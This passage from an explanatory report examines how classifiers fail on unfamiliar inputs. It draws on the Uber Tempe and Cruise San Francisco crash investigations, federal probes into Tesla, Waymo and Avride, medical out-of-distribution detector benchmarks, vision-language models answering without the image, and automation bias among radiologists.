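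Some of these errors are perception failures, in which the software misidentifies what is around it, such as by labelling a pedestrian as a car. Others are planning failures, in which the software perceives its surroundings well enough to choose a better action but still chooses a bad one. Most crashes involve both kinds of failure.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an SUV with an experimental driving system built by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The SUV was travelling at about 45 mph, with one operator behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, built a timeline from the vehicle's recorded data.

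Uber's system could label an object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", which meant unknown. It predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for that label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was usually to drive along the lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the system predicted that it would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions.

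| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
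| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, on a collision course |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, on a collision course |

The woman was crossing the road, but the system never predicted that she would keep crossing. When a label lasted long enough to build up a history, the system predicted that she would move along the left lane with the traffic. When the label changed, it usually predicted that she would stand still. Neither prediction put her in front of the SUV. At 1.5 seconds before impact she was partly in its lane, and the system planned to steer around her to the right, as if she were a fixed obstacle, but by 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so.

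The system never labelled her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing, because Uber's engineers had not allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The label could still have helped, because the system could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed movement if it kept the label long enough.

"Other" was in effect the "none of these" answer that an ordinary classifier lacks. But the next part of the software treated an unknown object as stationary, so the label did not protect the woman.

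### Why the car did not brake in time

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software then delayed braking for one second to allow time for it to check the hazard or for the operator to take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it feared false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to.

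When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, even the hardest braking the software allowed could not prevent the collision. Uber's design also ruled out hard braking that would only make a collision less severe. The system therefore sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

The braking limits were an obstacle too. Under the limit of 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², which is longer than the time remaining. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once within both limits would have lowered the impact speed only to about 35 mph. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later raised the 5 m/s³ limit to 20 m/s³. With that change, the same calculation gives an impact speed of about 23 mph.

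The sensors had detected something 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software labeled it wrongly. That was a failure of perception, whereas discarding the object's history and suppressing the brakes were decisions about how to handle an uncertain label. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to allow for people crossing away from crosswalks, and to brake even when braking can only soften an impact. Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through the new version and reported that it would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

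The SUV also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during tests, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy and a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

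### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane. A driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, then ran over her. It stopped, started again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise commissioned a report on its response from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one on the technical causes from the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines and criticises some of their conclusions. Koopman had no part in the company's investigation but relied on the data it published.

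The Cruise car correctly labelled and tracked both the Nissan and the woman until the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Before the Nissan's impact, their predicted paths had become consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for one. Within a second of that impact, the Cruise car began to lose track of her. It last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before its own impact, then began to brake and steer because something unidentified was in the road ahead. It hit her at 18.6 mph.

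An unknown label caused less harm here than in Tempe. Cruise's software treated everything that was not a vehicle or other large object as a person when it chose how to respond to a collision. Exponent therefore concludes that the unstable label did not contribute to the car's later movement.

The collision software's important mistake was to place her beside the car. Just before the impact, the car's body hid most of her from the lidar sensors the software used, leaving only a raised leg in view. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a pullover in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a mapping error caused the software to register it as being elsewhere, so the car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

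The car reached 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the system briefly detected but did not identify them. The car stopped only because her body held it back, which made a wheel slip and triggered a fault response. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have driven up to 100 feet.

The wrong position was a perception failure, while driving off after a collision without checking what the car had hit was a planning failure. Koopman thinks Cruise could have prevented the second by requiring a remote operator's approval. Pulling over was supposed to be the safe fallback, known as a minimal risk condition, but Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop, not necessarily the lowest possible risk. Cruise told the regulator in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), which covers 950 units, that its new software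 would have kept the car stationary.

It is less clear whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting her at all. Exponent's summary suggests that it might not have been able to stop even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. But Koopman cites a calculation elsewhere in Exponent's analysis showing that braking when she entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have prevented contact. She was then about 21.5 feet ahead, and the car was doing 18.4 mph. Stopping in that distance requires an average deceleration of 5.2 m/s² if the brakes act at once, or 7.5 m/s² if they act after a quarter of a second. That is hard braking, but a car can do it on a dry road. The Cruise car sent its first braking command about half a second after she entered the lane.

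### Federal investigations and recalls in 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent case of vehicles failing to perceive what was ahead involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras and requires the driver to supervise. In March 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, moved its investigation of the system to the stage that often precedes a recall. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. It concerns nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust.

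Tesla's software includes a component that works like an OOD detector for the cameras' view. It should detect when the cameras can no longer see well and alert the driver. NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the component either did not detect the problem or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In each case, the system also "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". Poor visibility is a covariate shift, because a car in fog looks different but is still a car. Tesla has since updated the component, but further analysis showed that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has not yet reached a final decision, and it suspects that some crashes went unreported because of gaps in Tesla's data.

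Waymo's cars seem to have had a planning problem with school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, but Waymo's driverless cars sometimes slowed or stopped and then drove past. According to Khaleej Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, the car stopped briefly, then continued while a student was crossing. Slowing or stopping first suggests that the software detected the bus and then made the wrong decision, though it might instead have lost track of the lights or the stop sign on the bus's side.

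Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to fix this. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was fully in place. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

Another Waymo recall followed an incident in April 2026, when an unoccupied car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio at about 40 mph. This case is harder to classify, because the car may have failed to detect the water, or may have detected it and judged the road passable. Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* reports that the company recalled up to 3,791 units and later paused its service in six cities after videos showed two more cars stopped in floodwater. Waymo first tightened weather restrictions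 and updated its maps, which makes its cars less likely to encounter a flood but no better at recognising one.

In May 2026 the same newspaper reported a federal investigation into Avride, whose cars carry Uber passengers in Dallas. The cars had been in 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin since the start of December, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. Investigators watched videos of Avride's cars merging into other vehicles' lanes, failing to slow behind cars and hitting stationary objects. They suspect "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", which could cover both perception and planning. A person was monitoring the system during each crash.

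### What it costs to hand over or stop

When a self-driving car uses a reject option to hand over control, the risk depends on the car's speed and on whether anyone is ready to take over. At 45 mph, a car travels about 20 metres every second.

About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. A car travelling at 45 mph covers 60 metres in that time. In the crash itself, she looked up about one second before impact, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it, and braked 0.7 seconds after it. These measured times come from one person on one trip, so they do not describe drivers in general.

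The NTSB also calculated how long an attentive driver would have had to react. The SUV came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and a driver who began full braking within the next 1.9 seconds could have stopped in time. A driver who needed three seconds to take over from that point would have braked too late. The system first detected something 5.6 seconds before impact, which left 3.5 seconds to begin braking, so an immediate alert might have been just early enough. But at that moment the system had detected only an object outside the SUV's path, and an alert for every such object would sound constantly on a city street.

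A supervisor may also stop paying attention. While the SUV was moving, the Tempe operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and phone records show that she was streaming a television show. Remote supervisors may connect too late. In San Francisco, Cruise's staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over.

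Braking whenever the software is uncertain can also cause crashes. NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking by Cruise vehicles in December 2022, according to Smart Cities Dive. In August 2024, Cruise recalled all 1,194 vehicles in its US fleet because older software could make them brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. Such braking can increase the risk of a crash, according to a copy of the recall notice, *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024).

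Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking, and human-driven cars are also hit from behind. The federal records on Cruise's recall also don't include a rate of false braking per mile, which an engineer would need to weigh false braking against missed hazards.

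Uber's experience after the crash suggests that some of the trade-off is avoidable. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it stopped suppressing emergency braking and made its other changes. But at the time it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, where false alarms may be rarer than on a fast road.

### What the records do not show

The NTSB's table for Tempe contains labels, predicted paths and speeds, but no confidence scores. Exponent describes the labelling in San Francisco as intermittent but doesn't give the underlying scores, and Cruise blacked out much of the technical detail before publication. The public accounts of the Tesla, Waymo and Avride cases describe what the cars did but don't report the software's confidence.

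These crashes are therefore evidence that wrong classifications can cause serious harm, but not that overconfidence caused it. In Tempe, the label switched several times in about a second, which could mean two labels had nearly equal scores and the system's confidence was low. It could also mean the software was confident in each label in turn as the sensor data changed. Either way, a stricter confidence threshold might not have helped. If it had changed more of the labels to "other", the system would have predicted even more often that the woman would stand still.

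It is also unclear how unfamiliar these inputs were. Uber has not disclosed how many examples of people pushing bicycles its training data contained, and Cruise has not disclosed how many examples of people lying on the road were in its training data.

### How often such crashes happen

A few detailed crash reports are weak evidence of the overall risk. Quinn Emanuel cites Cruise's statement that the San Francisco crash was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in over five million miles. Cruise published this figure on the day California suspended its driverless operations. Even if it is accurate, one injury is too few for a reliable rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one injury per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million.

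NHTSA counted 118 crashes involving automated driving systems nationwide in January 2026, 88 in February and 31 in March, according to the Dallas Observer. Without the number of miles driven, these counts don't show whether the cars became safer. They also don't show how many of the crashes were another driver's fault.

The NTSB told the Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, most of them in crashes linked directly to human error, and that automation could reduce such deaths significantly. An automated car could therefore be safer overall than one driven by a person, even if it made errors that no attentive person would make.

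A good record on a familiar route can hide a serious flaw. Before the crash, Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles. Its operators had occasionally met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, yet the software still assigned no goal to such pedestrians.

### What vehicle rules require

In its report on the Tempe crash, the NTSB noted that the United States had no federal safety standards or assessment protocols for automated driving systems. Submitting a safety self-assessment to NHTSA was voluntary, and the NTSB recommended requiring one from anyone testing these systems on public roads.

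In September 2026, the United States still had no national performance standards for automated cars. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Is NHTSA Investigating Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxis?* (2026), which draws partly on Reuters, describes a three-year, $5 million project to help develop the first such standards. Until they exist, no federal test specifies how well an automated car must recognise an unfamiliar object or how it must respond to one.

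Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and windshield defrosting, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A fully self-driving car needs no special approval if it keeps the usual driver controls. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger cannot steer or brake. NHTSA began examining the same day how Tesla had decided that the car met the standards and whether the company had treated some of them as inapplicable, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

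Automatic emergency braking, a requirement more directly relevant to the problem, becomes compulsory on new light vehicles in 2029. Otherwise NHTSA mostly acts after something has gone wrong, through crash reports, investigations and recalls.

Rules about broken parts also don't cover recognition errors well. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault in the Cruise car, and Koopman concludes that engineers must also look for "functional insufficiencies", where a system works as built but cannot handle the situation. The international standard ISO 21448, which is voluntary in the United States, covers such hazards, including how developers should search for dangerous situations they have not yet identified.

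The main international rule on deliberate interference is UN Regulation No. 155, which applies in the European Union and Japan but not in the United States. It requires manufacturers to assess and manage the risk of cyberattacks throughout a vehicle's life, but it does not set a minimum score for camera systems tested on false traffic signs.

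## Medical classifiers facing diseases and scanners they were not trained on

A hospital's classifier can receive unfamiliar inputs in ordinary use, without anyone tampering with them. For example, a program might be trained on MRI scans to tell healthy brains from brains with Alzheimer's disease. If a doctor gives it the scan of a patient with a stroke or a tumour, it can still only output "healthy" or "Alzheimer's", and neither label describes what is wrong.

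A scan can also be unfamiliar for reasons other than the disease. It may come from another make of scanner, or from the same scanner on a setting that makes fluid look bright instead of dark. Both are covariate shifts. The patient may move during the scan and blur the image, or a laboratory may use a different stain on tissue for the microscope. Somebody may even send the program a scan of the wrong organ.

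### Twenty-four detectors on medical images

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) built three benchmarks from 14 datasets and used them to test 24 post-hoc detectors. For each benchmark, they trained an ordinary classifier on one kind of image and then gave it other kinds.

| Benchmark | Task of the classifier | Covariate shifts | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
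| Tissue slides | Recognise dividing cells and their lookalikes | Other scanners | Other cancers, in people and dogs | Cervical and breast cells with other stains |
| Endoscopy | Name the instrument in gallbladder surgery | Smoke | Other instruments, bowel surgery, robotic surgery on pigs | Bowel polyps, eye surgery |
| Brain MRI | Tell healthy brains from Alzheimer's | Another scanner, another MRI setting | Strokes, tumours, CT scans | Heart, abdomen |

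The CT scans are a borderline case. They show the same people as the MRI scans, so the labels still apply, but the brain shrinkage that helps identify Alzheimer's is harder to see on CT. Gutbrod and colleagues therefore count them as near outliers, reasoning that nobody should expect the classifier to work on them.

The next table averages the results over the three benchmarks. It includes the best and worst detectors on each measure.

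| Detector | AUROC, near | FPR95, near | AUROC, far | FPR95, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 96.1% | 12.0% | 99.5% | 1.5% |
| ViM | 80.7% | 48.8% | 80.0% | 47.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.6% | 62.6% | 76.0% | 43.6% |
| Softmax confidence | 53.2% | 91.7% | 64.0% | 70.9% |
| KLM | 50.8% | 89.4% | 57.8% | 85.1% |
| Energy | 48.8% | 92.3% | 62.8% | 72.8% |
| DICE | 44.5% | 92.8% | 41.8% | 83.7% |

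At several depths of the network, MDSEns measures how far an image's features lie from the centre of each class, relative to how much familiar images vary. ViM combines the energy with a measure of how unusual the image's features are. KLM compares the class probabilities with typical ones, and DICE computes the energy using only the most important weights in the last layer.

The values in the FPR95 column are almost certainly the share of familiar images that a detector refuses when it catches 95% of outliers, which is the definition Zhang and colleagues use. The paper describes FPR95 differently, as the error rate when a detector accepts 95% of familiar images. But each value for a single dataset equals a whole number of images divided by the number of familiar test images (251, 427 or 181).

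Far outliers were sometimes harder to detect than near ones. In endoscopy, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 50% on near outliers and 33% on far ones. Part of the reason is that the classifier confidently labelled pictures of bowel polyps "no instrument", which counts as a detection failure even though the label was correct for 990 of the 1,000 pictures.

### The brain scans

For the classifier of healthy and Alzheimer's brains, the AUROC depended far more on the detector than on the disease.

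| Detector | Stroke | Tumour | Another scanner | Heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 98.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| ViM | 98.2% | 97.0% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.3% | 96.7% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Softmax confidence | 63.3% | 49.3% | 54.5% | 77.2% |
| Energy | 55.8% | 51.4% | 47.9% | 63.7% |
| DICE | 18.3% | 27.8% | 36.7% | 20.9% |

A confidence threshold would not have helped detect scans with tumours, because the classifier was about as confident on them as on familiar scans. Its outputs for "healthy" were nearly the same on stroke patients as on familiar scans. On scans made with the other MRI setting, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 19%, which means that in about four out of five pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar scan, the classifier was more confident on the unfamiliar one.

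### Detecting the scanner instead of the disease

Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the near-perfect figures for MDSEns may be misleading. MDSEns is the only one of the 24 detectors that uses the network's early layers, which respond to simple properties such as edges and colours. A new scanner or stain changes these properties, whether or not the disease is new.

The tissue slides allow the effect of a new cancer to be separated from that of a new scanner or stain. On the five sets of near outliers that differed in both the cancer and the scanner or staining, MDSEns had an AUROC of at least 98.9%. On the two sets with a new cancer but the same laboratory, scanner and stain, its AUROC was only 71.5% and 73.8%. To catch 95% of the outliers in those two sets, it would have had to reject 84% and 87% of the familiar images.

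The same doubt applies to the brain scans. The stroke and tumour scans came from different collections than the Alzheimer's scans. The researchers matched their resolution and removed the skull, but differences between scanners may remain. MDSEns also perfectly separated scans of healthy and Alzheimer's brains taken on one scanner from those taken on another. The benchmark contains no stroke patients scanned alongside the original patients, which is the case a hospital would most often face.

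Gutbrod and colleagues argue that detecting a new scanner is useful in itself, because a classifier trained on few images may not work on scans from that machine. If a hospital replaced its scanner, the detector would reject nearly every patient's scan, and the hospital would have to retrain the classifier or at least show that it still worked.

MDSEns had another advantage that it would lack in practice. It weights each layer using examples of both familiar images and outliers, and the researchers tuned the other detectors' settings on such examples too. These examples came from the same collections as the near outliers in the test, whereas a hospital can't tune its detector on a disease it doesn't expect.

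Poor images were even harder to detect. When light smoke from the surgery filled part of an endoscopy picture, the AUROC was 46% for MDSEns and only 64% even for ViM. The smoke was often away from the instrument, and the classifier relied mainly on instruments. In heavy smoke, which hid the instrument, MDSEns reached 84%.

### Why the leaders on photographs fall behind

Gutbrod and colleagues also ran the detectors on ImageNet's everyday photographs. The table compares the AUROC on near outliers.

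| Detector | Medical images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 96.1% | 54.5% |
| ViM | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| SCALE | 59.7% | 81.4% |
| Softmax confidence | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Energy | 48.8% | 76.4% |
| DICE | 44.5% | 75.2% |

SCALE, which rescales the final features before computing the energy, ranked first of the 24 detectors on ImageNet and tenth on medical images. Detectors that use the logits or probabilities generally did better on photographs, while those that use the features did better on medical images.

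The proposed explanation is that medical images resemble each other more than ImageNet images do. The standard deviation of pixel brightness was about 0.15 for the tissue slides and endoscopy images, compared with 0.23 for ImageNet. The medical classifiers also had between two and seven classes instead of a thousand. Familiar medical images may therefore form a few tight groups in feature space, where an outlier stands out by its distance from them. ImageNet images form many loose groups, so distance is less useful for detecting outliers.

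This can't be the whole explanation, because pixel brightness varied equally on the tissue slides and in endoscopy, yet the features outperformed the probabilities by 10 percentage points of AUROC in one and 21 in the other. Gutbrod and colleagues leave the precise reasons to future research.

The reason the probabilities fail is clearer. When the endoscopy classifier answered "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar pictures and 94% on pictures of robotic surgery on pigs, where the tools were different. The features of the robotic tools were close to those of graspers, so the classifier labelled any instrument that did not clearly belong to another class as a "grasper". This is an example of the feature overlap that Pearce and colleagues describe.

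### Skin conditions absent from training

An older study, *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, took a classifier trained only on melanomas and ordinary moles and tested it on actinic keratoses (rough patches caused by sun damage) and seborrheic keratoses (harmless growths), which it had never seen. The classifier was less confident on both than on moles, as it should be, but about as confident as it was on melanomas. A confidence threshold strict enough to make it refuse to classify the new conditions would therefore make it refuse many melanomas too.

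The researchers also trained a version that could decline to answer, using the gambler's loss, which rewards the network for abstaining when it is likely to be wrong. It abstained on the unseen conditions no more often than on melanomas, probably because it had learned during training which familiar images were difficult but had no unfamiliar ones to learn from.

Skin-lesion classifiers can also fail on much stranger inputs. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging Using Multi-Exit Class Activation Maps* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested them on chest X-rays. With a 50-layer network, softmax confidence separated the X-rays from skin pictures with an AUROC of 55%, and at the usual threshold the system accepted 99% of the X-rays.

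The study's own detector, MECAM, finds the parts of the picture that contributed most to the label, covers them, and runs the picture through the network again. Covering the lesion in a familiar picture changes the features a lot. An X-ray has no skin lesion to cover, so its features change less. MECAM reached an AUROC of 99% and accepted 3% of the X-rays. All the outliers in the study were very different from the training pictures, such as head scans and everyday photographs, so the study did not test whether MECAM can detect a skin disease the network was not trained on.

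### Newer detectors for near outliers

Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, tested a detector on diseases and cell types that they had left out of training. The detector uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. It adds noise to a new image in five steps and records how the network's estimate changes from one step to the next. If the changes are unlike those for familiar images, the detector classifies the image as an outlier.

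Two pre-trained models, one for colour images and one for greyscale, gave an average AUROC of 83% on near outliers, and the calculation takes about 55 milliseconds per image. Scores ranged from 65% on one set of tissue images to 92% on another. On skin conditions the AUROC was 77%, compared with 76% for the best competing method. The pre-training has to use medical images. A model trained on ImageNet did worse than guessing on X-rays of pneumonia.

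*DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to distinguish one new image from the whole training set. This takes few rounds of training if the image is an outlier, so the number of rounds serves as the familiarity score. The hospital and the developer exchange only the network's weights, so the scan stays with the hospital and the training data with the developer. The better of two versions compares the scan only with training images of the class that the classifier predicted for it. The FPR95 figures again seem to be the share of familiar images refused.

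| Outliers | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, DIsoN | FPR95, DIsoN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays with a pacemaker | 63.4% | 83.9% | 60.5% |
| Skin pictures with a ruler | 61.5% | 88.0% | 40.1% |
| Breast ultrasound with written notes | 54.3% | 66.6% | 67.9% |
| Tissue slides, near outliers | 55.2% | 69.0% | 80.9% |
| Tissue slides, far outliers | 81.1% | 98.3% | 5.0% |

DIsoN did better than softmax confidence in every test, but it refused 40% to 81% of ordinary patients, which would make it hard to use. It also takes between 40 seconds and four minutes per image. On the two tissue sets with a new cancer and an unchanged scanner, its AUROC was 61% and 60%, below the 72% and 74% of MDSEns, which Wagner and colleagues did not include in their comparison. Detecting an unseen disease on a familiar scanner therefore remains the least solved problem, although it matters most.

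### General models that answer without the image

If a doctor asks a vision-language model whether an X-ray shows an enlarged heart but gives it a picture that is not an X-ray, some models reply that it is not an X-ray, while others answer the question anyway.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) replaced every X-ray with the same patch of noise or the same photograph of a cat and asked models whether various findings were present. Gemma-4-26B declined to answer 840 times when shown the noise and 1,599 times when shown the cat, usually replying in the cat trials that it could see no chest. When it and the other models that relied on the image did answer, they always answered "no". They still correctly answered between 25% and 41% of the questions they had got right with the real X-rays, all of them questions for which "no" was the correct answer.

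Two models seemed to depend very little on the image. Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 87% of its correct answers when given the noise or the cat instead, and LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medicine, kept all of them. With no image, Mistral answered "yes" only 1.6% of the time and still kept 86% of its correct answers, so nearly all of those must have been "no". A model can therefore score well on such questions by guessing that the patient has nothing wrong.

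A comparison system that used only the image erred in the opposite direction, reporting the finding in 77% of the noise trials and 84% of the cat trials.

A missing image should be the easiest case, because the model only has to detect that it is missing. Gemma-4-26B declined every question whose image had been removed, but Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64% of its correct answers. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) gives two examples of models answering without the image, one about a malformation at the base of the brain and one about gas-filled cysts in the wall of the colon. Most models still chose a diagnosis, often the right one, and only GPT-4o consistently abstained. Even the right answers are not reassuring, because the models must have guessed them from the question or remembered them.

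A missing photograph matters less when the patient can describe the problem. *IMCBench* (2026) simulated consultations about skin conditions and withheld the photograph in some of them. Scores for how well the models handled uncertainty fell by an average of 0.08 points on a five-point scale. Most of the drop came from Claude Opus 4.6, whose score fell by 0.19, while the scores of two other models barely changed.

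### How sure the models say they are

A vision-language model can also state its confidence in words or as a percentage. Byun (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested three families of models, ranging from 2 billion to 38 billion parameters, on questions about medical images and found overconfidence in all three. Using larger models did not solve the problem, and neither did asking a model to reason step by step or to state its confidence in different ways. Byun recommends correcting the confidence afterwards, as temperature scaling does, and adding a signal from a program that checks whether the answer matches the image.

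Further training can also improve confidence estimates. Carman (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, trained two small models with a penalty based on the squared gap between the stated confidence and the correctness of the answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.25 at 50%. The training also used versions of each question with and without the image, and with intact or altered text, to measure how much the answer depended on the image. The training reduced the calibration error by at least 60% and improved the separation of right from wrong answers by at least 26%.

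As with ordinary classifiers, good calibration on these questions doesn't guarantee low confidence on a disease the model has never met.

### A missed disease and a false alarm

Chow's rule, as applied to the road signs, counted every wrong action as equally bad. In a clinic, the two kinds of error cause different harms. Missing a brain tumour delays the patient's treatment, while reporting disease in a healthy brain leads to worry and further tests, some of which carry risks.

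Suppose, with invented figures, that a missed disease does 1,000 units of harm, a false alarm 50 and a handover to a doctor 5. If q is the chance that the patient is ill, answering "healthy" has an expected harm of 1,000 × q, and answering "ill" has an expected harm of 50 × (1 − q). The program should give an answer only when its expected harm is below that of a handover, so it should answer "healthy" only if q is below 5/1,000 = 0.005, and "ill" only if q is above 1 − 5/50 = 0.9. Clearing a patient therefore requires more than 99.5% confidence, compared with 90% for raising an alarm.

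The detector's false alarms are also a problem. Suppose 1,000 brain scans include 10 strokes, and the classifier would call all 10 healthy. In the published results used for the table, ViM refuses 8.3% of familiar scans and softmax confidence refuses 85.6% when each catches 95% of strokes.

| Policy | Familiar scans refused | Strokes missed, on average | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 10 | 10,000 |
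| Softmax confidence | 848 | 0.5 | about 4,790 |
| ViM | 82 | 0.5 | about 960 |
| A doctor reads every scan | 990 | 0 | 5,000 |

If softmax confidence is used to detect unfamiliar scans, the classifier saves almost nothing compared with having a doctor read every scan. ViM would make the classifier worthwhile if it recognised strokes from the hospital's own scanner as well as it does those in the benchmark. The calculation leaves out the classifier's mistakes on familiar scans and assumes that the doctor is always right.

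### When clinicians see a wrong suggestion

That last assumption is weakest when the doctor has already seen the program's answer. People tend to accept an automated suggestion and overlook evidence against it, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

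| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. However, the AI was simulated, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate for a product a hospital would keep using. Radiologists who saw a real system fail that often might trust it less. The figures also compare radiologists' results after correct and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how well the same radiologists would have done without the AI.

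False alarms had a similar effect in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels, with and without marks from an AI that looks for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery. On some scans, the AI wrongly marked harmless variations. Inexperienced readers judged those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with its false marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The groups were small, so the last result doesn't prove that experts are unaffected.

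Warning clinicians about an unreliable label may not stop them from following it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, another review, cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. When a system flags an input as a possible outlier, withholding the label is probably safer than showing it with a warning.

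### Whether a displayed confidence helps

Displaying a classifier's confidence could help a doctor decide when to doubt its label, but only if the confidence is lower when the label is wrong. For the robotic tools in endoscopy, confidence was higher when the label was wrong, so a surgeon who relied on it would have trusted the errors most.

A classifier's confidence score may also reassure people without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their reading of a mammogram after seeing the AI's output. Those who changed the BI-RADS category gave mixed reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had missed, while those who changed only their confidence mostly said they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

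*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave trainees a sometimes incorrect numerical risk for each breast image, alongside a written interpretation. This is close to how a hospital might present an AI's answer. But because the number and the interpretation appeared together, the design can't separate their effects. Testing that would require showing the same wrong label to three groups of readers, one with high confidence, one with low confidence, and one with no stated confidence.

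### Evidence that the combination helps

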